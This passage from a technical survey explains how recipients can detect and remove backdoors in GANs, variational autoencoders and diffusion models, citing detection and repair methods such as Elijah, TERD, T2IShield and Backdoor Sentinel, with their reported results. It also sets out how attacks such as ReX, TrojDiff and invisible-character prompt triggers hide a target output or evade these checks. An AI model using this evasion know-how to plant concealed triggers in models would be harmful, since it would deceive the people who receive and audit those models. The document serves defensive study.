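With white-box access, a recipient can compare the weights directly. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in 2026, first compares the structures of two language models and classes them as related if their specifications are identical. In unclear cases, it also compares patterns in the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relations between token embeddings. The first stage is not enough for a recipient who suspects a swap because, as Help Net Security points out, a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently.

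Lineage tests can expose a model that its supplier has mislabelled, but they are poorly suited to finding a backdoor. An attacker who wants to avoid detection keeps the model's ordinary outputs close to the original's, which also makes the tampered copy look like a genuine descendant. The same problem arises with GANs. A recipient could feed the same latent inputs to the delivered generator and the named original and compare the pictures, but the digit generator that Rawat and colleagues tampered with using ReX would have passed easily, because its ordinary outputs were almost identical to the original's.

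## Inspecting and repairing a GAN or variational autoencoder

Comparing ordinary outputs cannot expose a backdoor if the attacker has left those outputs almost unchanged. To find it, the recipient has to examine the network itself or search for inputs that produce unusual outputs. Rawat and colleagues proposed several such checks and tried some of them on their own tampered models. They assume the recipient has the model's files, and perhaps some training data or an idea of the target, but doesn't know the trigger and can't train a generator.

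The table lists the checks from least to most demanding. Of the attacks in the table, BAAAN and TrAIL train a backdoored generator from scratch, ReD retrains an already trained generator, and ReX adds units to one.

| Check | What the recipient needs | What it exposed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and weights | The model's files | A second generator with a switch; ReX in small GANs |
| Activations and gradients | The files and a computer that can run the model | No published results |
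| Mass sampling | Any way to run the model | Poisoned training data |
| Search for a suspected target | The files and a guess at the target | Poisoned training data, BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD; ReX only in a variational autoencoder |

### Structure and weights

A recipient can find a second generator with a switch by reading the model's structure, without running it. ReX leaves a less obvious structural sign, blocks of zeros in the weight matrices. Rawat and colleagues could detect the attack from these blocks in all their small GANs.

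Very large biases are another warning sign. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, and an attacker may need an extreme one if the trigger is extreme. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 100 latent numbers by 0.1 and adds the results. The sum is usually between −3 and 3 on ordinary inputs, but it is 1,000 if the trigger sets every number to 100. With a bias of −50, the unit would stay inactive in normal use and activate strongly on the trigger.

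The recipient should also be suspicious of layers that do no useful work but interfere with gradients, which the later search relies on. A gradient shows how the output changes when each input number changes slightly. A layer that rounds its values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A layer that takes an exponential and then a logarithm returns its input unchanged, but numerical errors can spoil the gradient.

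Finally, an unusually large model may have needed the extra capacity to hold a second behaviour. This is hard to judge because legitimate designs for the same task can differ greatly in size. For example, the GAN that Rawat and colleagues used for handwritten digits had about twelve times as many weights as their variational autoencoder for the same digits.

The attack on StyleGAN avoids most of these signs because the trained layer that replaces the copying step looks ordinary. Rawat and colleagues conclude that only a search for the target seems able to detect it. That is too pessimistic if the supplier calls the model StyleGAN, because the recipient can find the replacement by comparing the model with the published structure. If the supplier presents the model as its own design, the recipient has no published structure to compare it with.

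### Activations and gradients

The next checks require running the model, but no training data. The recipient feeds in several thousand ordinary latent inputs and records how strongly each unit responds. Units that never respond to these inputs may respond only to a trigger. Networks without a backdoor can also have inactive units, so an inactive unit is only a reason to look more closely.

The same runs can show whether the gradients are usable. The recipient computes them for many inputs and looks for gradients that vanish, become extremely large, change from one run to the next or jump erratically between neighbouring inputs. If small random changes to the weights or inputs change the outputs far more than expected, the supplier may have fitted the network too closely to a hidden objective.

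Rawat and colleagues report no detection rates for these checks. The checks need few resources, so they are still worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The gradient test still helps the recipient judge whether to trust a later search that finds nothing.

### Why a tampered generator must leak

Sampling relies on the chance that an attacker cannot confine the target perfectly to the trigger. The detection probability is the chance that one ordinary random input produces an output outside the legitimate data. Proposition 2 in Rawat and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which it cannot be zero:

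$$\left.\begin{array}{l} \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{trigger}} \subseteq \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{sample}} \\ \operatorname{dist}(\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{target}}, \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{data}}) \ge \varepsilon > 0 \\ G^* \text{ is continuous} \\ G^*(z^*) \in \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{target}} \text{ for every trigger } z^* \end{array}\right\} \Rightarrow \Pr\big[G^*(Z) \notin \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{data}}\big] > 0.$$

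In words, the triggers lie within the range of ordinary sampling, the target outputs differ from all legitimate data by at least a distance ε, the generator's output has no sudden jumps, and the backdoor works.

The argument starts with a trigger z*, for which the generator outputs a target. Since the generator is continuous, inputs close enough to z* give outputs less than ε away from that target. All legitimate data are at least ε away from it, so none of those outputs are legitimate. These inputs form a small region around z*, and ordinary sampling has a positive chance of landing in it.

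The size of the region depends on how quickly the output changes as the input moves. If moving the input by one unit never changes the output by more than L, all inputs within a distance of ε/L of the trigger leak. An attacker therefore benefits from a generator whose output changes very quickly near the trigger. When Rawat and colleagues generated pictures from inputs around their triggers, the devil's face was replaced by ordinary digits within a very short distance.

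A region that sounds large can have a tiny probability. With 100 latent numbers, two random draws are typically about 14 units apart. Even if every input within one unit of a typical trigger leaked, the probability of an ordinary draw landing there would be only about 10⁻¹⁰¹.

The proposition also has exceptions. A generator with a switch is not continuous, so it need not leak. If the target outputs could pass for legitimate data, as with subtly biased records, there is no gap ε. A supplier can also prescribe an unusual sampling distribution with holes and put the trigger in one of them. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a mixture of many bell curves, and consider any non-standard sampling distribution a possible warning sign.

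### What sampling can find

If the detection probability is p, the chance of seeing nothing suspicious in n independent samples is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of being bad, the chance of seeing no bad outputs in 1,000 samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A recipient needs about 3,000 samples, or roughly 3/p in general, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Detection probability p | Chance of missing it in 1,000 samples | Chance of missing it in a million samples | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
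|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0 | About 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 37% | About 3 million |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | About 10³⁹ |

The last row comes from an example in Rawat and colleagues. Suppose a generator takes 128 latent numbers, the trigger's numbers are all positive, and the generator produces the target for every all-positive input. That region is very large, but a random input falls in it only if all 128 numbers are positive. Each has a one in two chance of being positive, so p is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A recipient who drew a million samples a second for 14 billion years would have less than a one in 100 trillion chance of seeing the target.

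The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises a bad output. At one second per picture, a person would need about 35 eight-hour days to look at a million, so a computer has to choose which ones to show. It can rank the samples by closeness to a suspected target or by distance from the training data. If neither is available, it can group similar outputs and pick those furthest from the centre of any group. Generators without a backdoor also produce odd pictures, so many of those selected will be harmless.

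Sampling is still worth doing, because it catches crude poisoning and puts an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves by accident. If a reliable check of a million outputs finds nothing, the recipient can be 95% confident that the probability of a bad output is below three in a million. A service that generates 100 million pictures could still produce up to about 300 bad ones.

### Searching for a suspected target

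A recipient who suspects a particular target can search for an input that produces it. With x for the suspected target, the search tries to find

$$\min_z \|G^*(z) - x\|^2.$$

The search starts from a random latent input, computes the gradient of the distance, moves the input slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, and repeats. Rawat and colleagues ran each search from five starting points. They gave it the exact target image, a devil's face, but not the trigger.

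The table compares this search with mass sampling by squared-error distance from the devil's face. The search column shows the worst result over several triggers, on the assumption that an attacker would choose the trigger that is hardest to find.

| Generator | Version | Closest of a million samples | Closest output found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, digits | Honest | 1,820.4 | 820.64 |
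| GAN, digits | BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 0.0814 |
| GAN, digits | TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.0983 |
| GAN, digits | ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.0021 |
| GAN, digits | ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.51 |
| Variational autoencoder, digits | Honest | 1,756.9 | 961.12 |
| Variational autoencoder, digits | TrAIL | 1,792.2 | 0.3733 |
| Variational autoencoder, digits | ReD | 1,760.0 | 0.0274 |
| Variational autoencoder, digits | ReX | 1,756.9 | 0.0238 |
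| GAN, CIFAR-10 | Honest | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | BAAAN | 337.3 | 0.2179 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | TrAIL | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | ReD | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | ReX | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

No sample from any tampered generator resembled the devil's face. In eight of the eleven cases, the closest sample was about as far from the face as the honest generator's closest sample. In the other three (TrAIL on both GANs and BAAAN on CIFAR-10), it was clearly closer, which suggests some leakage. Recipients would struggle to use that difference, because they normally have no honest generator to compare against.

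The search recovered the face almost perfectly in nine of the eleven cases. In all nine, the output it found was closer to the face than the average output for the planted triggers. The search may therefore find an input other than the attacker's trigger, but that input still proves that the model can produce the target.

The search failed only against ReX on the two GANs. On CIFAR-10, it ended further from the face in the tampered generator than in the untampered one. Rawat and colleagues suspect vanishing gradients. The original and added units work separately through most of the widened layers, and the added units contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs. A small change to such an input would hardly affect the added units, so the gradient would not point towards the trigger. The search succeeded against ReX on the variational autoencoder, which the researchers attribute to that model's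 much smaller size. A smaller network might give the search a smoother surface to descend. The researchers tested neither explanation directly.

A modified search worked better against ReX, though the paper gives no figures for it. This search looked for inputs that make the added units respond strongly, instead of inputs that produce the target image. It requires knowing which units the attacker added, and Rawat and colleagues doubt that a recipient would know this. In the small GANs, however, the blocks of zeros would reveal those units, so a recipient who inspects the weights first might be able to use the modified search. The tampered StyleGAN has no such blocks, and the paper gives no results for any search on that model.

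### The need to guess the target

Giving the search the exact target image made the test much easier than a real inspection. A recipient who fears an offensive picture doesn't know which one the attacker chose. Squared-error distance makes this worse because it doesn't reflect what the pictures show. Rawat and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between features instead, such as the summaries an image classifier computes. A search could then aim for pictures that the classifier associates with stop signs. They also suggest searching for outputs that differ as much as possible from the training data or from the generator's usual outputs. They report no results for either variant.

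Some recipients can make a good guess at what output an attacker would hide in the model, and search for it. A hospital that receives a generator of artificial patient records can search for real records that the supplier could have seen, and a company can search for its competitors' logos. A general search for anything harmful is much less likely to succeed.

### Honest generators can produce strange images too

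A search can find a recognisable target even in a model that has no backdoor. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, used almost the same search to make GANs with no backdoor produce pictures unlike anything in their training data. They added a penalty that kept the statistics of the latent input close to those of an ordinary draw.

The researchers tried 128 target pictures, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 latent numbers reproduced them with an average squared error of 0.0106 per value. With 512 latent numbers, the error fell to 0.0037, and the results were visibly close to the targets. The search worked better on generators trained on varied pictures than on those trained on uniform ones. It failed on a generator of digits with coloured backgrounds and, in further experiments,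 on one type of GAN with a different network structure.

For generators with normally distributed inputs, all the latent inputs that Pasquini and colleagues found passed a statistical test for normality. A service that accepts latent inputs from outsiders therefore cannot rely on such a test to reject malicious ones.

A recipient should judge a search result by how closely it matches the target. An error of 0.0037 per value adds up to a distance of about 11 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The successful searches in tampered CIFAR-10 generators ended at distances between 0.002 and 0.5, which is a clear gap even if the brightness scales differed. The gap could be smaller for large generators, which can reproduce more.

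A simple control is to run the same search on several harmless images that are about as complex as the suspected target and equally unlike the training data. If the generator reproduces the suspected target far better than the harmless images, a backdoor or an ownership mark is a likely explanation. This control doesn't require a clean copy of the generator, but neither team tested it.

### Repair by pruning

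A recipient may want to repair a suspicious generator instead of rejecting it, or repair every delivered model as a precaution. Rawat and colleagues tested one method, adapted from Fine-Pruning, a defence for classifiers that removes rarely active units. They ran 10,000 ordinary inputs through each tampered digit GAN, measured the average strength of the activations after its first layer, and switched off the weakest first.

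Switching off half of the activations changed the ordinary digits only a little but disrupted the target for TrAIL, ReD and ReX. The trigger then produced a normal digit with ReX, but with TrAIL and ReD it produced a distorted image that was neither a digit nor a clean copy of the target. That distortion may be enough if the target is an embarrassing image, such as a devil's face, but a distorted personal record might still reveal personal information.

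Pruning hardly affected the target in the generator backdoored with BAAAN, Salem and colleagues' method. Rawat and colleagues suggest that this generator had more capacity than it needed, so half of its activations were enough for both behaviours. They call the experiment preliminary. It covered only small digit GANs, and they could measure success because they knew the trigger. *Diff-Cleanse* later reported that setting trigger-sensitive channels to zero in diffusion models changed the backdoor without removing it, which is another reason for caution.

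### Repair by distillation

A recipient can also use distillation, the technique behind ReD, to train a new network to imitate the delivered generator on ordinary inputs only. The loss is ReD's stealth term without the fidelity term, so this needs no training data either. Since the new network practically never receives the trigger during training, it is unlikely to learn the trigger's effect.

Rawat and colleagues tested this on the four tampered digit GANs, using new networks of the same size. The last column shows how much the ordinary outputs changed, as an average squared-error distance.

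| Attack | Target distance before repair | Target distance after repair | Change in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1,417.7 | 14.4 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2,304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2,314.3 | 24.1 |

After the repair, the trigger no longer produced the target in any of them. But for TrAIL and BAAAN, the triggered outputs were still closer to the devil's face than any of the honest generator's million samples, the closest of which was at a distance of 1,820. Rawat and colleagues also found these two the hardest to clean. Leakage may be one reason for TrAIL, since a network that imitates ordinary outputs also learns any traces of the target in them.

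The repair changed the ordinary digits far more than ReD or ReX had. A distance of 24.1 is still only about 0.03 per pixel, but the paper reports no FID for the repaired generators, so it is unclear how much quality they lost.

Distillation also copies anything wrong with the ordinary outputs, so it would not remove the faint patterns that Lu and colleagues' tampered generators put into ordinary pictures to mislead a classifier.

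Distilling larger models may take too many resources. Rawat and colleagues warned in 2021 that distillation might be impractical for StyleGAN, which has 26 million weights. That is small by current standards, but training a good copy from scratch still takes skill that the recipient may lack. It is also unclear whether squared error is a suitable measure for training a copy of a large generator.

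### Why further training may not be enough

Continuing to train the delivered generator takes less computation than training a new one. Rawat and colleagues recommend training it to reproduce its own ordinary outputs, in the hope that it will lose the backdoor. Neural networks often lose abilities that new training does not exercise, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Evidence from ownership marks is less encouraging. In Ong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 GAN, setting five of the latent numbers to −10 triggered the hidden logo. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on its ordinary task, without the part of the loss that maintained the logo. The logo's similarity to the original fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, while the FID worsened from 26.5 to 30.5. The similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.83 in a super-resolution model and from 0.90 to 0.85 in a model that translates one kind of picture into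 another. All three stayed above 0.75, the level above which the researchers consider a logo unmistakable.

Planting a new logo by the same method destroyed the old one. The old logo's similarity fell to 0.49 in the GAN, 0.17 in the super-resolution model and 0.15 in the translation model. This is a poor repair, because it leaves a new hidden behaviour in the model, and the GAN's FID rose to 35.7. But it shows that further training can damage a backdoor if it changes how the model responds to triggers.

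A supplier may also be able to make a hidden feature more durable. In *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained GANs so that an invisible watermark survived random changes to the weights. This made it more robust to fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, with a negligible effect on image quality. The watermark appears in every picture and has no trigger, so the result does not prove that a backdoor could be equally durable, but a recipient should still not assume that changing the weights will break one.

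Checking whether a repair has worked is difficult too. All these teams knew the trigger or had a way to read the watermark. A recipient who knows only the target can repeat the search after the repair to see whether it still finds the target, but one who knows neither the trigger nor the target has no direct way to measure success.

### Securing the random numbers

By controlling the latent inputs, a recipient can reduce the risk from a backdoor it has not found. Rawat and colleagues recommend securing random number generation for this reason. The recipient should write its own sampling code, take seeds from a secure source with a large range, and keep outsiders from choosing them. It should also use a standard sampling distribution unless the supplier gives a good reason for another.

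The software that supplies the random numbers also needs protection. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), replacing this software was enough to steer a diffusion model's pictures. The model's weights stayed unchanged, so inspecting them could not have revealed the attack.

These measures do not help if the trigger covers a large share of ordinary inputs, or if the mere existence of the hidden output would harm the recipient.

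### The evidence since 2021

No one appears to have independently replicated Rawat and colleagues' defence experiments. Lin and colleagues' review of benchmarks for backdoor research lists several for classifiers, one for language models and their own for diffusion models, but none for GANs or variational autoencoders. Nearly everything known about these checks therefore comes from Rawat and colleagues' tests on small models that they had tampered with themselves.

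The variational autoencoders in modern diffusion models are also much larger than the one in the tests, which turned 100 random numbers into a digit. The one in Flux, a current image model, reduces a picture's height and width by a factor of eight, according to *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025). Its decoder therefore produces a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from a grid of 128 by 128 positions, each holding several numbers. The decoder's inputs come from the denoising process and resemble small pictures, so a recipient who samples it with plain random noise would be testing inputs that hardly occur in use. For mass sampling, the recipient should instead run the whole system and inspect its final pictures. The recipient can still examine the decoder's structure and weights separately.

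## Testing and repairing a diffusion model

Searching for a suspected target exposed most of the backdoors in small GANs, but the same search is hard to run on a diffusion model because the gradient would have to pass through as many as 1,000 generation steps. Researchers therefore mostly look for the trigger instead of the target.

A recipient first has to decide where the trigger might be, because tests on the starting noise do not work for triggers in the prompt. *T2IShield* (2024) points out that a prompt attack leaves this noise unchanged.

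### Finding a trigger in the noise

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, published the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. It relies on the part of the trigger that a BadDiffusion network includes in its answer. At the first generation step, this part is about half the trigger. Over many random draws the ordinary noise averages out to zero, so the average answer is also about half the trigger. Elijah looks for a pattern τ with this property:

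$$\min_\tau \big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|.$$

M is the network's output, T is the step at which generation starts, and λ is 0.5 for ordinary diffusion models. If the real trigger adds 1 to a pixel, the average output at that pixel is 0.5, and the candidate τ = 1 gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The search needs the model's weights but no images.

A clean network should treat the added pattern as more noise and return nearly all of it, so no large pattern satisfies the equation. But the search always produces some pattern, so the recipient must still check whether it is a real trigger.

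To do this, Elijah adds the pattern to a batch of random noise, generates pictures and calculates two numbers. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is close to zero if they all show the same target. The total variation loss measures how noisy the pictures are. Clean models usually produce poor pictures when their input contains a strange pattern, so low values point to a backdoor. A recipient who has only clean models for comparison can set each threshold so that, for example, 5% of those models would fail.

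An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, and report a detection accuracy close to 100%. However, the uniformity score assumes a single target image, and TrojDiff can make a model produce a whole class of images. TrojDiff also trains the network to return only the ordinary noise, without any part of the trigger, so Elijah's equation does not describe it well.

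### TERD's search

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, found a way to search without knowing how much of the trigger the network returns. They add the same candidate trigger r to two different noises, ε₁ and ε₂, and subtract the true noise from the network's answer in each case. The remainders should be equal, so their difference should be zero:

$$\min_r \big\|\,[M(x_1)-\epsilon_1] - [M(x_2)-\epsilon_2]\,\big\| - \lambda\|r\|.$$

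Here x₁ and x₂ are the noisy images that contain the trigger, and λ is a small weight. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to a pixel, the two noises are 0.5 and −0.3, and the network returns half the trigger. Its outputs are 1.0 and 0.2, so both remainders are 0.5 after subtracting the noise. With TrojDiff both would be zero, which works equally well. The last term favors larger patterns because without it r = 0 would be a perfect solution for any model.

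The recipient would need the target picture to build x₁ and x₂. But near the start of generation, the picture contributes almost nothing to the noisy image, so TERD uses random noise instead. This yields a rough trigger after 3,000 rounds of adjustment. TERD then generates a picture from the rough trigger in ten steps, treats that picture as the target and refines the trigger over another 1,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10 models, the search took 11 to 24 minutes on one data-centre processor, while training such a model took 30 to 54 hours.

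TERD tests a model using the recovered trigger, without comparing pictures. For each value r in the trigger, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ordinary noise and noise shifted by the trigger. If the trigger changes only the mean, this divergence is r²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average divergence, while a small patch raises the variance. For example, adding 0.5 to each of 100 values gives an average of 0.125 and a variance of zero. Adding 2 to just four of them gives an average of 0.08 and a variance of about 0.15. On a clean model, the search should end near zero, so both the average and the variance are low. TERD flags a model if either measure is more than three standard deviations above its mean for clean models.

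Mo and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 models, using only clean models to set the thresholds.

| Attack | Backdoored models Elijah caught | Clean models Elijah flagged | Backdoored models TERD caught | Clean models TERD flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 21.6% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| TrojDiff | 47.5% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 58.3% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Elijah did far worse in these results than An and colleagues reported for the same attacks, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the test models or the set-up. Mo and colleagues found that the triggers Elijah recovered were sometimes too inaccurate to produce good pictures of the target. TERD's triggers weren't exact either, but a rough trigger is enough if it is clearly different from zero.

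TERD also made no mistakes on portrait models, score-based models and consistency models. It used the same detector as for CIFAR-10, which is useful because few recipients could train the 100 clean models used to set the thresholds.

### Rejecting triggered noise

Once TERD has recovered a trigger, the recipient can use it to filter inputs. For each incoming noise x, the filter compares how likely x is with and without the trigger, and rejects x if the trigger makes it more likely. If the trigger only shifts the noise, this means rejecting x whenever

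$$\|x-r\|^2 < \|x\|^2.$$

For a trigger that adds 1 to each of 100 values, a filter that has the exact trigger would reject about one in 3.5 million ordinary inputs. Each check took less than 0.003 seconds in Mo and colleagues' tests. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the filter correctly classified every clean and triggered input for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

The filter is useful for a service that accepts starting noise from outsiders, but a recipient that draws its own noise has little need for it. Neither team tested the filter on damaged pictures that users upload for repair, which can also carry a BadDiffusion trigger into the model.

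### Triggers that are harder to recover

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) reports that Elijah and TERD work well only in standard cases, such as when the trigger is a white box. Both often failed to recover complex triggers or triggers planted with little poisoned data. Elijah's results in *TEMPO-Diffusion* also varied widely between datasets.

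Truong and Le's own method, PureDiffusion, extends Elijah's search from the first generation step to many steps. To do this, they calculate how much of the trigger each step should remove. They also use the fact that two different noises with the same trigger should move towards the same target during generation. They then examine the recovered trigger, as TERD does, and the similarity of the pictures that trigger produces, as Elijah does.

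Truong and Le tested PureDiffusion on ordinary and score-based diffusion models with various triggers and targets, and reported near-perfect detection accuracy. The trigger it recovered sometimes produced the target more reliably than the attacker's own. But PureDiffusion doesn't include a way to repair the model, and it relies on similar pictures, which again assumes a fixed target.

Papers on later attacks also report lower detection rates for some of these methods. Apart from Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the comparisons come from teams promoting their own newer methods, so a recipient should treat the near-perfect scores with caution.

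### Removing a noise trigger

Elijah repairs a model by training it to give the same answer with and without the recovered trigger:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\|M(\epsilon+\tau) - M(\epsilon)\|.$$

On its own, this loss could also pull the model's outputs for ordinary inputs towards the backdoor, so the method keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference for those inputs. The repair needs clean pictures, but the suspect model can generate them. An and colleagues found that the generated pictures worked about as well as a tenth of the real data. Simple fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor.

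Lin and colleagues applied Elijah's repair to four attacks on CIFAR-10 models. In the table, a larger error means triggered outputs are further from the target, so the repair worked better.

| Attack | Error against the target before repair | After repair | FID before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
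| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

The repair worked best on BadDiffusion, with almost no loss of quality. For TrojDiff, it damaged ordinary pictures and had little effect on the target. Switching to another sampler, which leaves the weights unchanged, raised the errors for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion about as much as the repair did. An error of this size therefore does not prove that a repair has removed the backdoor.

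An and colleagues did not design Elijah to counter InviBackdoor. Elijah's repair left the backdoor fully intact but greatly improved the ordinary pictures, so a recipient who judged the repair by picture quality would have considered it a great success.

### Attention maps and triggers in the prompt

Most published tests for prompt triggers check one prompt at a time and do not search for unknown triggers. They can expose a backdoor only if someone submits the trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring a running service than for deciding whether to accept a model.

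T2IShield examines the cross-attention layers, which produce a map for each word showing the parts of the picture it influences. With an ordinary prompt such as "a dog sitting on the sofa", the map for "dog" highlights the dog and the map for "sofa" highlights the sofa. With a triggered prompt, the maps for different words can become nearly identical because the target fills the whole picture.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises the two ways T2IShield measures this similarity. One uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, to measure how consistent the maps are. The other uses covariance matrices, which record how the maps vary together. If T2IShield flags a prompt as suspicious, it locates the trigger and edits the model to treat the trigger as empty text.

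Maps that look alike are a good sign of a fixed target image, but not every prompt attack produces them. Lin and colleagues saw the similarity clearly with VillanDiffusion's prompt attack, which replaces the whole output with one image, but did not see it with EvilEdit, which replaces only one object.

### Small changes to the prompt

A recipient can also alter every prompt slightly before the model reads it, to try to break the trigger. In 2024, Chew and colleagues proposed four ways to do this: replacing words with synonyms, translating the prompt into Spanish, replacing foreign lookalike characters with Latin ones, and randomly deleting, swapping or inserting characters. This requires no access to the weights. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, the method is good at blocking triggers but poor at detecting them, so the recipient may never learn that the model has a backdoor.

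Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield's repair and synonym replacement on attacks that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat instead of a dog. The last two columns show how well the model followed ordinary prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Attack success without defence | With T2IShield | With synonyms | Ordinary prompts followed, T2IShield | Ordinary prompts followed, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
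| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83.6% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% | 84.2% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 0% | 83.2% |

T2IShield stopped every attack, but the repaired models no longer followed ordinary prompts at all. Before the repair, they had scored between 71% and 84% on those prompts. Either the repair ruined the models or something went wrong in the test, and Lin and colleagues do not discuss which.

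Replacing words with synonyms helped against the two tested triggers made of visible text, "[V] dog" and "beautiful dog". It failed against Rickrolling's lookalike character and BadT2I's invisible space, and BadT2I succeeded twice as often as before. A synonym tool cannot replace a character that is not a word, so the benchmark probably understates what the full method can do. Replacing lookalike characters, for instance, should work better against Rickrolling.

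Against VillanDiffusion's fixed image, both defences moved the output away from the target but made images from ordinary prompts much worse. The error relative to the target rose from 0.001 to about 0.16 with T2IShield and 0.08 with synonyms. The FID on ordinary prompts rose from 28.8 to 64.6 with T2IShield and 138.8 with synonyms. The benchmark therefore contradicts Mo and colleagues' claim that prompt backdoors are easy to stop by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the results.

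### Monitoring the denoising steps

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for a disturbance in the way the picture develops. On ordinary prompts, a network's noise predictions change little from one step to the next. A trigger often causes a sudden jump as the picture turns towards the target. Their test calculates the average squared difference between the predictions at neighbouring steps and flags a prompt if any difference exceeds

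$$\mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t,$$

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation at step t for 500 clean prompts. The factor kₜ ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean prompts vary a lot to 6 where they vary little. If the mean at a step is 0.010, the standard deviation 0.002 and the factor 2.5, the limit is 0.015.

The test needs the model's noise predictions but not its weights, so an auditor could use it on a hosted model if the supplier agreed to hand over the predictions. That agreement may be hard to get, and a dishonest supplier could falsify the predictions.

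Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would be right about half the time. They compared their method with T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I. UFID needs only the finished images and checks whether they stay unusually similar when the input changes. NaviT2I measures changes in the network's activity at the start of generation. The table shows the share of prompts each method classified correctly, using the better of T2IShield's two measures.

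| Attack | Target | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | Fixed image | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 51.6% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, whole sentence | Patch | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | Replaced object | 51.0% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| DreamBooth | Replaced object | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

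Every method did best on the fixed-image attack. T2IShield did little better than guessing on three of the other four attacks, and even Backdoor Sentinel was wrong about a quarter of the time when the target was a replaced object. On SDXL, a larger model, Backdoor Sentinel's accuracy was 66% to 68% for replaced objects and 88% to 92% for patches. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a 2024 model with a different design, the researchers had to change the measure and tested only BadT2I, where accuracy was 77% and 85%.

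These accuracy figures combine missed triggers and false alarms. Suppose the errors for BadT2I's invisible character were evenly split, so that 6.2% of clean prompts raised an alarm. A service with a million prompts a day, ten of them triggered, would get about 62,000 false alarms and nine correct ones. Such a test is therefore useful for choosing prompts to inspect more closely, but not for blocking every prompt it flags. Accuracy also drops sharply if the clean baseline uses a different guidance setting, which controls how strongly the model follows the prompt.

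### Repair from a single suspicious prompt

Wang and colleagues' repair starts with one triggered prompt, and nobody has to identify which part is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that include the original wording unchanged. The suspect model and a reference model each generate pictures from these prompts. The repair then trains the suspect model to follow the path towards the reference pictures and penalises it for following the path towards its own malicious ones. Training covers only the part of generation where the test found the disturbance. The repair took about three minutes on one data-centre processor.

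The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID compares pictures generated from ordinary prompts with a clean model's pictures rather than with real ones.

| Attack | Attack success before repair | After repair | FID before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, whole sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
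| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

On SDXL, the repair reduced attack success to 5.5% or less and raised the FID by at most about six points. The improvement for DreamBooth on version 1.4 may be partly because the training makes the model's pictures more like the reference model's.

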